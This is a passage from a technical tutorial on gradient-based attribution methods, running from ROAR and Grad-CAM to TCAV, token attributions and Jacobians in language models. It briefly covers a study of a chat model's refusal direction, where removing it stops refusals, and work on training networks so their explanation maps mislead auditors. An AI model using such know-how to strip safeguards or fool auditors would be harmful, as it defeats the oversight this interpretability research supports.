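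Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, removes the top-ranked ones, and trains and tests new networks on the modified images. A better ranking should produce a larger fall in accuracy. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

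The table gives accuracy after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels, averaged over five retrained networks. The Sobel filter is an edge detector.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
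| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Plain gradients did worse than random rankings on all three datasets and at every level of removal. These rankings kept the sign of each derivative, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative came last, whereas the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues would make it bright. Hooker and colleagues also squared the values, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result for gradients therefore applies to signed rankings.

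Like SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad start from the gradients of noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad computes their variance, so the two are almost the same when the average gradient is near zero. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

The difference in shape may explain much of their success. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so a retrained network can often recover from scattered holes but not from one large hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random pixels with removing a random rectangle from bird photographs. Neither choice uses any information about a network. With half the area removed, accuracy was 71.0% for the pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90%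 removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

They then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such confounds. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. A good ROAR score is therefore weak evidence unless the compared maps are about equally smooth. SmoothGrad-Squared may still be informative, since a map that correctly highlighted whole objects would also be smooth.

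Song and colleagues also prove the point with two-pixel images, where each pixel is 0 or 1 at random and the label equals the first pixel. Suppose one map highlights whichever pixel the network relies on, while another always highlights the first. The second map can't distinguish between networks, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing the pixel it highlights always removes the label information.

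Retraining also means that the test measures a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so its accuracy may stay high even after the researcher removes everything the original relied on. Without retraining, the results depend on how the test is set up. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the size of the removed pieces, the values that replace them and the class whose confidence is measured as choices that matter.

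### Images with known evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested directly whether pixels with larger derivatives matter more. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the derivative, trained one network on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom k%, and compared the accuracies:

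DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with small derivatives carry more usable information than those with large ones.

For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random for most values of k on Fashion MNIST. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%. So ignoring the signs of the derivatives, which had helped in ROAR, did not make the largest ones a reliable guide to what the network uses.

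The results were much better for networks trained adversarially, on inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Their DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets and increased when the training allowed larger alterations.

DiffROAR relies on retraining, so the shape of the masks may affect its results too. To avoid this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a fixed pattern of lines. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

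Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they placed the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

A two-input example shows how leakage can happen. Suppose the evidence is a value of +1 or −1 at one of two positions, and the other position is 0. The score S = x₁ + x₂ classifies every input correctly. At (1, 0), all the evidence is at the first position, yet the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient is correct because a signal at the second position would change the score, but it doesn't show where the evidence is in this input. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (1, 0) here, though this remedy may fail in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block isn't blank.

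The linear score has the same gradient for every image, but a more flexible network could in principle have larger derivatives where the signal is in each image. Shah and colleagues prove that ordinary training doesn't always produce this pattern. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified BlockMNIST, the gradient can be equally large at every position where the signal might appear and zero elsewhere. The map then shows which positions matter for the task as a whole, but not which one matters in a particular image.

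Their paper leaves open why adversarial training reduces leakage. Adversarial training produces a different network, so the resulting maps describe what that network does and do not explain the original network.

### Stability under small changes

A map can also change for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Kindermans and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the inputs and adjusting the network to compensate. Take the two-unit network from the introduction, whose score at (2, 3) is 14 and whose gradient there is (3, 4). Add 10 to both inputs and change the units to

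P = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 20)
Q = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 34)

At (12, 13) the score is still 14 and the gradient is still (3, 4), but gradient times input changes from (6, 12) to (36, 52). Integrated gradients gives (5, 9) both before and after the shift if the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (10, 10). If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the result after the shift is about (6.1, 7.9). The plain gradient passes this test, but the results of the other two methods depend on which point is treated as zero.

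Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) kept the network fixed and searched for small changes to an image that altered the map but not the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites later work that did the same with imperceptible changes. This is possible because a gradient can change quickly while the score barely changes. For example, the function 0.001 sin(10,000x) always stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope goes from 10 to −10 within a distance of about 0.0003.

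Heo and colleagues (2019) altered the network instead, training it further so that its maps became misleading while its accuracy stayed nearly the same. Similarly, Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a shift common to all logits can change their gradients without changing any prediction. Such manipulation matters most when an auditor examines a network whose developer wants to hide something.

### Vision transformers

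Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, using 1000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects.

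For the ResNet-50, the brightest pixel of the plain saliency map fell inside the object's bounding box in 82% of photographs. For five of the seven transformers, it did so in 58% to 66% of photographs, about the same as the 61% for a random point. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total brightness that lies within the object's outline. This share was 44% for the ResNet-50, 30% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and 18% for a random map. So the transformer's map was still related to the object, but its brightest pixel was a poor guide to the object's location.

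Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed under small changes to the input, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. The plain saliency map scored 0.77 on the ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad reduced these scores to 0.24 and 0.70, and increased the share of brightness inside the outline from 30% to 40% on ViT-B/16. The methods' rankings on the bounding-box test had an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks, so a method that works well on a convolutional network may not work well on a transformer.

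These networks also differ in size, and Nishankar and colleagues do not claim to have separated the effect of size from that of architecture. Localisation is only a rough proxy for what a network uses, because the network may rely on the background. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that Grad-CAM maps for transformers also depend on choices that authors often leave unstated, including where in the network to take the features and how to turn the tokens back into a picture.

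### Do the maps help people?

An imperfect map could still help someone predict or correct a network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which participants saw a few images with a classifier's predictions and, in one condition, an explanation, then predicted the classifier's output on new images. One experiment used a classifier of huskies and wolves that had learned a bias, so participants who relied on what they knew about the animals would predict its output badly. In this research, uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the classifier, which suggests that a bad map can be worse than no map.

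*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested adding saliency maps for experts who already had concept-based explanations and could correct the model's concepts. Their accuracy was 81.7% with the maps and 75% without. The study was small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so it is only weak evidence of a benefit. In a companion study of laypeople, being able to correct the model improved accuracy only when the model was inaccurate, and the paper suggests that participants trusted the model too much.

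Other studies measure satisfaction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and made them trust it. Such ratings can show which maps people prefer, but a map can be convincing without depending much on the network. Asking people to predict a network's output is a better test. When Yin and Neubig tried this with a language model, gradients raised people's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

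### Failures of the gradient and failures of the map

Two of these problems come from the gradient itself. It can change sharply between images that look identical, and it can be large where evidence might have appeared but did not. The derivative is correct in both cases, but sensitivity may be the wrong quantity for showing what the network used. Drawing the map differently can't fully solve these problems, although smoothing makes the map more stable and adversarial training produces networks with less leakage.

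Other problems come from the steps that turn the gradient into a picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values that would help distinguish one network from another. Multiplying by the input makes the photograph visible even when the gradient is random, and makes the result depend on which pixel value is encoded as zero. Removing signs hid the effect of random weights on integrated gradients but improved the ranking of pixels by plain gradients in ROAR, so its effect depends on the method.

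People also misread saliency maps by treating sensitivity as contribution. An outline that matches the object may come from the photograph or the network's architecture, so it doesn't by itself show that the network used the object. To claim that the network used a region, a researcher also has to change that region and measure the effect, preferably trying several kinds of replacement.

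## Taking the gradient at a hidden layer

A saliency map can show that a zebra's flank matters to the "zebra" score, but not whether the stripes, the outline or the colour is responsible. Activations in a network's hidden layers correspond more closely to such features than single pixels do. The backward pass reaches these layers before the input, so researchers can stop it there and use the gradient with respect to the activations.

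### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each filter in this layer produces a feature map, a small grid of activations showing where in the photograph the filter's pattern occurs. The filters respond to things like object parts, and the grid still records where those parts are, which the fully connected layers after it no longer do. The method has four steps:

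1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradient over the Z positions of each map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. The first is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 2 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left cell, −0.5 in the two right-hand cells and 0 in the bottom left. After the last step, only the top left cell is bright.

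Up to step 3, Grad-CAM is nearly gradient times input applied to a hidden layer, except that it uses the average gradient of each feature map instead of the gradient at each position. Averaging reduces noise, but it also hides cases where a pattern supports the class in one part of the image and counts against it in another. Averaging loses no information if the network itself averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, because the gradient is then the same at every position. For such networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map as an older method, class activation mapping, up to a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

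In the ImageNet localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area above 15% of the Grad-CAM map's maximum. With one guess per image on a VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the pixel-gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues. The network's top label was right for 69.6% of the images. Among those, the box was accurate enough to count as correct about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with pixel gradients. Some of the gap may come from the different ways of turning a map into a box.

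The maps are coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, and maps from earlier layers of a ResNet separated the classes much less well. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the map and multiplied it by a guided backpropagation map. The result shows details such as a tiger cat's stripes, but nearly all its information about the class comes from the coarse map, because guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class.

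### Concept vectors

Grad-CAM still only highlights regions of one photograph. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to find out whether a network's predictions for a whole class depend on a concept that a person can name, such as stripes.

They begin by finding a direction for the concept. They run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, and train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart by their hidden states at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each picture x of a class, they then compute the directional derivative of the class score along v:

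D(x) = ∇S_c(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the picture's hidden state at that layer. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which D(x) is positive. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra pictures have the gradients (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, 0). The directional derivatives are 2.6, −0.2, 1.0 and 1.2, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes.

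A high TCAV score can easily arise by chance. At any one input, half of all directions raise the class score. If the gradients of the zebra pictures point roughly the same way, nearly any random direction will raise the class score for almost all of them or for almost none, and its TCAV score will be close to 1 or 0. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis that the mean TCAV score is 0.5.

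For the zebra class in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, vectors for "dotted" had high TCAV scores at one middle layer, which would suggest that dots make a picture more zebra-like. Kim and colleagues discarded these vectors because their scores failed the test. Among the concepts whose vectors passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

Passing the test shows that the effect is consistent, but not necessarily that it is important. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 would be highly significant. The reruns change only the random pictures, so if most of the striped pictures happened to show animals on grass, the vector would partly represent grass in every run.

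Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often a random word replaced the caption. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture.

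Fifty people then looked at saliency maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because TCAV summarises a whole class and starts from the two concepts in question, while each person saw four photographs at a time. The result is still strong evidence that people can't reliably tell from a saliency map which concept matters more to a network.

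TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought to test. This is a limitation, but it also lets specialists check a network against what they know. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The network did often misclassify mild cases as moderate, and the doctor consulted by Kim and colleagues wanted it to give this sign less weight.

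### Gradients at word vectors

In a language model, the earliest vectors with a useful gradient are the word embeddings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the formula of Simonyan and colleagues to them in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to classify the sentiment of film reviews: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, which has gates that control what it keeps in memory, and an LSTM that reads in both directions. Each word had a vector of 60 numbers, and the maps showed the size of the derivative for each number. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had the largest derivatives at "hate".

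Li and colleagues also found that the simple network's map clearly failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", where it emphasised only the second clause. The network correctly classified the full sentence as very negative, but confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. It must therefore have relied on "I hate the movie", where the derivatives were small, which again shows that sensitivity differs from contribution.

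Sixty numbers per word are hard to read, and most users want one. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out that nearly every gradient method needs such a reduction when applied to text. There are three common choices. Take a word with the embedding e = (4, 3) and the gradient g = (0.6, −0.8):

- The length of the gradient, ‖g‖, is 1. This is the fastest rate at which any small change to the word's vector could raise the score.
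- The dot product, g · e, is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. This is the rate of change as the word's vector grows longer without turning. It is also a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the word.
- The mean of the gradient's components is −0.1. It describes the effect of adding the same amount to every component, which has no obvious meaning for a word.

The gradient's length measures sensitivity, and the dot product estimates contribution relative to a baseline of zero. The example shows that the length can be large when the dot product is zero.

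### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens to the training data to find out which reduction works best. They inserted the tokens at random places in film reviews and online comments, and set the labels of these altered texts by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In the "token in context" rule, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

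The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. Networks trained on the mixture classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while networks trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Those trained on the mixture therefore used the planted tokens to classify these texts. Bastings and colleagues ranked the tokens by each method and measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked first for one-token rules, or in the top two for two-token rules.

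The table gives the range of precision over three datasets. BERT is a transformer that reads the whole text at once.

| Network and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times embedding | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
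| LSTM, gradient times embedding | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

The plain length of the gradient worked best for BERT, though some earlier researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. On LSTMs, gradient times embedding usually did better. The LSTM's precision of about 0.5 on two-token rules generally means that the gradient length found one token and missed the other. On the comments dataset, a reader would have to go down to rank 26 on average to find both tokens in context for the LSTM, but only to rank 2 for BERT.

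Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. They tested one trained copy of each network. Rules about single words are the easiest kind to see in a row of shaded words, so the results don't show that gradient length would work for other rules, such as one about sentence structure.

### Tests on larger models

Recent tests on large language models are less favourable to the plain gradient. These tests remove words from ordinary text, where nobody knows which words really matter. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* replaced the embeddings of the words ranked most important with zeros and measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still gave to the correct token. It then repeated the measurement keeping only those words. The score is the result from keeping the words minus the result from removing them, each combined over different numbers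 of words, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times embedding | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient was hardly better than a random ranking on factual completion, and worse than random on the other two tasks. This need not conflict with the BERT result. A planted token alone decides the label, so changing or removing it has a large effect. In ordinary text, several words may support the same answer, and the model may be insensitive to small changes in any of them. The test also sets words to zero, which is the baseline that gradient times embedding and some forms of integrated gradients assume.

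*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in a popular removal test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Methods with higher average attributions get better scores because more words are kept. On film reviews, random attributions scored 0.132 and the plain gradient 0.087, but the test kept about 80 words for the random attributions and only 21 for the gradient.

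They rescaled the attributions so that every method kept the same expected number of words, and tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets. When they kept the words with high attributions, the plain gradient scored higher than random attributions on both models, averaging 0.500 against 0.427 and 0.467 against 0.365. When they removed those words instead, the gradient scored higher on one model (0.878 against 0.779) and slightly lower on the other (0.490 against 0.499). Most methods had an advantage only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words, so there is little evidence that these methods rank the most important words first.

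Grad-CAM has language-model versions too. Huang and Chan's own method weights each component of an attention layer's output by its gradient, as Grad-CAM weights feature maps. It had the best average on both models in the removal version of the test. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023) applies Grad-CAM at the hidden layers of BERT and a related model, and uses the model's output layer to connect the result to the input words.

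In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a milder planted shortcut to study how a model processes words, which a ranking of the words does not show. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in good reviews and another's only in bad ones, in about 0.3% of the data. The names misled the model but did not fully determine its predictions. Inserting the name from the bad reviews into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%.

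Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of activation patching to trace much of the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers. These heads attend to the name and add a vector that favours one label. Copying in just this pathway from a run with the "bad" actor reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. They measured how strongly a head favours a label by taking the inner product of its output with the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors. This treats the difference as the direction that supports one label over the other, an assumption that is almost right at the last layer but can be badly wrong at earlier ones.

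### The residual stream at the last layer

The score of a token is the inner product of its unembedding vector u with the normalised final hidden state h. The gradient of the score with respect to h would be u if there were no normalisation, but the backward pass also has to go through the division by the root mean square r.

For a hidden state with d components and no learned constants, r = ‖h‖/√d and the score is S = (u · h)/r. Increasing the component hⱼ changes the numerator at the rate uⱼ, but it also changes r, at the rate hⱼ/(dr). The quotient rule gives

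∇S = (1/r) × (u − ((u · h)/‖h‖²) h)

The second term subtracts the part of the unembedding vector u that lies along the hidden state h, so the gradient is the part of u perpendicular to h, divided by r. If the normalisation has learned constants, the same formula applies after each component of u is multiplied by its constant.

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the root mean square of h is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, so the score is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85. The part of u along h is (0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it from u leaves (0.64, −0.48). Dividing by 3.54 gives a gradient of about (0.18, −0.14).

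The second component of the gradient is negative, even though u is zero there, because increasing h₂ makes the vector longer and the normalisation then shrinks h₁ more. A small step along u still raises the score, at a rate of 0.18, compared with 0.23 along the gradient.

Gradient times activation gives 3 × 0.18 for the first component and −4 × 0.14 for the second. With unrounded values these are 0.54 and −0.54, so the total is exactly zero, although the score is 0.85. The total is zero for every hidden state and every token because the normalisation cancels the length of h. Scaling h therefore doesn't change the score, so the gradient is at right angles to h. This means that gradient times activation can't be used here to divide the score among the components.

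*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for LayerNorm, a normalisation that also subtracts the mean. Software adds a tiny constant ε to the variance to avoid division by zero. Backpropagating through LayerNorm multiplies the sum of gradient times activation by ε/(ε + variance). If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the sum shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size.

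To fix this, they treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this gives u/r = (0.28, 0), whose dot product with h is 0.85, the whole score. But (0.28, 0) is not the true gradient. Raising h₁ from 3 to 3.1 increases the score by 0.018, as the true gradient predicts, while the altered gradient predicts 0.028. The altered gradient is suited to dividing up the score, but predicting the effect of small changes requires the true one.

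Attention causes the opposite problem, because it multiplies attention weights by vectors that also depend on the input. For a simple product ab, gradient times input gives ab for each factor, or 2ab in total. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants too. When they added or removed parts of the input in order of relevance, their method beat the existing ones on most tasks. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) takes the idea further by writing a language model's output for a given input almost exactly as a matrix times that input. It reports that many of the matrix's strongest directions correspond to concepts related to the predicted token.

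Normalisation may also explain part of BERT's poor results with gradient times embedding. BERT adds each token's word embedding to a vector for its position and one for its text segment, and normalises the sum before the first layer. This makes the gradient's dot product with the sum almost zero for every token. Its dot product with the word embedding alone is therefore almost exactly the negative of its dot product with the other two vectors, which don't depend on the word. Using the gradient's length instead avoids this problem.

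### Earlier layers

The hidden state at an earlier layer ℓ affects the score only through the layers after it. Their combined effect on small changes is described by the Jacobian J, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of component i of the final state with respect to component j of the earlier one. To find how component j affects the score, we multiply each entry in column j by the score's derivative with respect to the matching component of the final state, and add up the products. In matrix form, this is

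∇S at layer ℓ = Jᵀ × (∇S at the last layer)

where Jᵀ is the transposed Jacobian, with rows and columns exchanged.

Each block adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix I plus a matrix B of the derivatives of its output. The identity passes the gradient back unchanged, and Bᵀ adds a correction. When many layers lie between the hidden layer and the class score, these corrections compound and can outweigh the unchanged gradient.

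One feed-forward block is enough to change the direction completely. Suppose the earlier state is (2, 1) and the block adds (1, 3), which gives the same final state (3, 4) as before. Suppose also that the block's first output doesn't react to small changes, while its second output rises by 1 for each unit of the first component and falls by 2 for each unit of the second. Then

B = [0, 0; 1, −2] and J = I + B = [1, 0; 1, −1]

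where a semicolon starts a new row. The gradient at the last layer is (0.18, −0.14). Multiplying by Jᵀ gives 0.18 − 0.14 ≈ 0.05 for the first component and +0.14 for the second, so the gradient at the earlier layer is (0.05, 0.14). The second component now supports the token, because the block reverses its effect. The two gradients are about 108 degrees apart, so adding the last layer's gradient at the earlier layer would lower the score.

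Gradient times activation is no longer zero here. It is 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.14, which comes to 0.23 using unrounded gradients. In most current language models, each block normalises a copy of the stream, while the stream itself continues at full size. Doubling the earlier state to (4, 2) therefore leaves the block's output at (1, 3). The final state becomes (5, 5), which points in a different direction from (3, 4), and the score rises from 0.85 to 1. The length of an earlier state can therefore matter, because it affects how large the state is relative to what later blocks add. But 0.23 is far from 0.85, so the products do not divide the score among the state's coordinates at this layer either.

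A common shortcut is to leave out the Jacobian. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier hidden state, as if no layers remained. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that this amounts to setting J to the identity, which is correct at the last layer but not justified in the same way at earlier ones. It cites research finding that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. Gema and colleagues make a similar assumption when they score attention heads by their output along an unembedding vector, and acknowledge that the assumption is more accurate near the model's output.

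A single backward pass from the score gives the product with Jᵀ, so computing the gradient doesn't require the whole Jacobian J. For Llama-3.1-8B, J has 4096 × 4096 entries, almost 17 million, and computing it takes thousands of backward passes.

The resulting vector is as hard to interpret as any hidden state. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) translate gradients into lists of tokens by projecting them into the vocabulary. They study the weight gradients used in training and show that these matrices combine vectors from the forward and backward passes, so the same translation works for both kinds of vector.

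### Positions and prompts

The derivation so far covers a single position. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the model computes the score of "France" from the final state at "of", so the gradient at the last layer is zero at every other position. At earlier layers, the state at "Paris" can affect the score by changing the information that attention copies or by changing how much a later position attends to "Paris". The gradient includes both effects.

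The Jacobian from "Paris" to "of" has no identity term, because the stream at one position isn't added to the stream at another. The unembedding vector of "France" therefore isn't passed back directly to "Paris", so there is even less reason to expect it to be a supporting direction there. In a left-to-right model, the gradient is always zero at positions after the one being scored.

The gradient also depends on the prompt. The attention weights, the feed-forward gates and the size of the hidden state all differ from text to text, so the same score can have different gradients at the same layer and position. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open language models, using encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and news. The sizes of the strongest effects varied between texts and differed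 from those of the average Jacobian.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that concept in the prompt. A hidden state for "France" might raise the score of "France" in one text and of "Paris" in a text that asks for a capital. To isolate the general tendency, the paper averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) multiplies the transpose of such an average by each token's unembedding vector, as above, to get a direction for that token. The gradient for a single prompt shows only which small change at this position would raise this score in that prompt.

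### The gradient of an internal direction

The derivation applies to any number the model computes, not just a token's score, because every such number has a gradient with respect to the states before it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses this to study what leads a chat model to refuse a request.

The study builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that many chat models have a refusal direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The study looked for what produces the direction in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Its score was the inner product of the refusal direction with the hidden state at layer 15, at the last position of the prompt. It then computed the gradient of this score at layer 5. The gradient is Jᵀq, where q is the refusal direction and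 J is the Jacobian between the two layers, so it doesn't involve an unembedding vector or the final normalisation.

To interpret the gradient, the study compared it with the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to recognisable topics. The study took the inner product of each feature with the gradient, as TCAV does with a concept vector, and summed the results over all positions in the prompt.

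The three test prompts were harmless but close to what the model would refuse, and the model answered all of them. The table lists some of the features the gradient ranked highest.

| Prompt | Features that would raise the refusal score |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment with a new bacterium | death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
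| Getting a client to transfer money as payment | danger, scams, hiding |

The features with the most negative values for the hugging prompt included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, all of which make a hug seem innocent.

The study then added individual features to the hidden states of the prompt at layer 5, usually at the highest strength they reach in normal text. In the examples it reports, the model now refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. With the "scam" feature added, the model answered the question about payment by saying it would not help scam people. For the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features changed the refusal score much less than the top three did. This is good evidence that the gradient found features that can cause a refusal, even though adding them changes the hidden state by much more than the small step a gradient describes.

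It is weaker evidence about how the model handled the original prompts, because the ranking doesn't account for whether a feature was active. The "sexual content" feature may have been inactive on the hugging prompt, in which case the result means only that the model would have refused if the feature had been active. Multiplying each value by the feature's activation would estimate its contribution, as Batson and colleagues at Anthropic did for the features that link athletes to their sports. The refusal texts are also poor evidence of the model's reasons, as a reader of the study pointed out, because a model may decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards.

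The study was a short exploratory project that used three hand-written prompts and an arbitrary choice of layer (layer 5). It did not analyse prompts that the model already refuses. On those prompts, the refusal score may have levelled off, which would make the gradient small even for the features that caused the refusal.

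## Predicting the effect of changing a hidden state

The refusal study changed the hidden state by much more than the small step a gradient describes. Researchers test how well gradients predict the effect of such large changes by comparing the predictions with the results of activation patching.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes one forward pass per component. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1024-token prompt. Patching each of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

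Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", and store each component's activation a.
2. Run it on a second prompt, such as "City: Beijing, Country:", and store each activation a′.
3. Choose a number L that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "Spain", and compute its gradient at every component with one backward pass on the original prompt.
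4. For each component, take the inner product of the change in activation with the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

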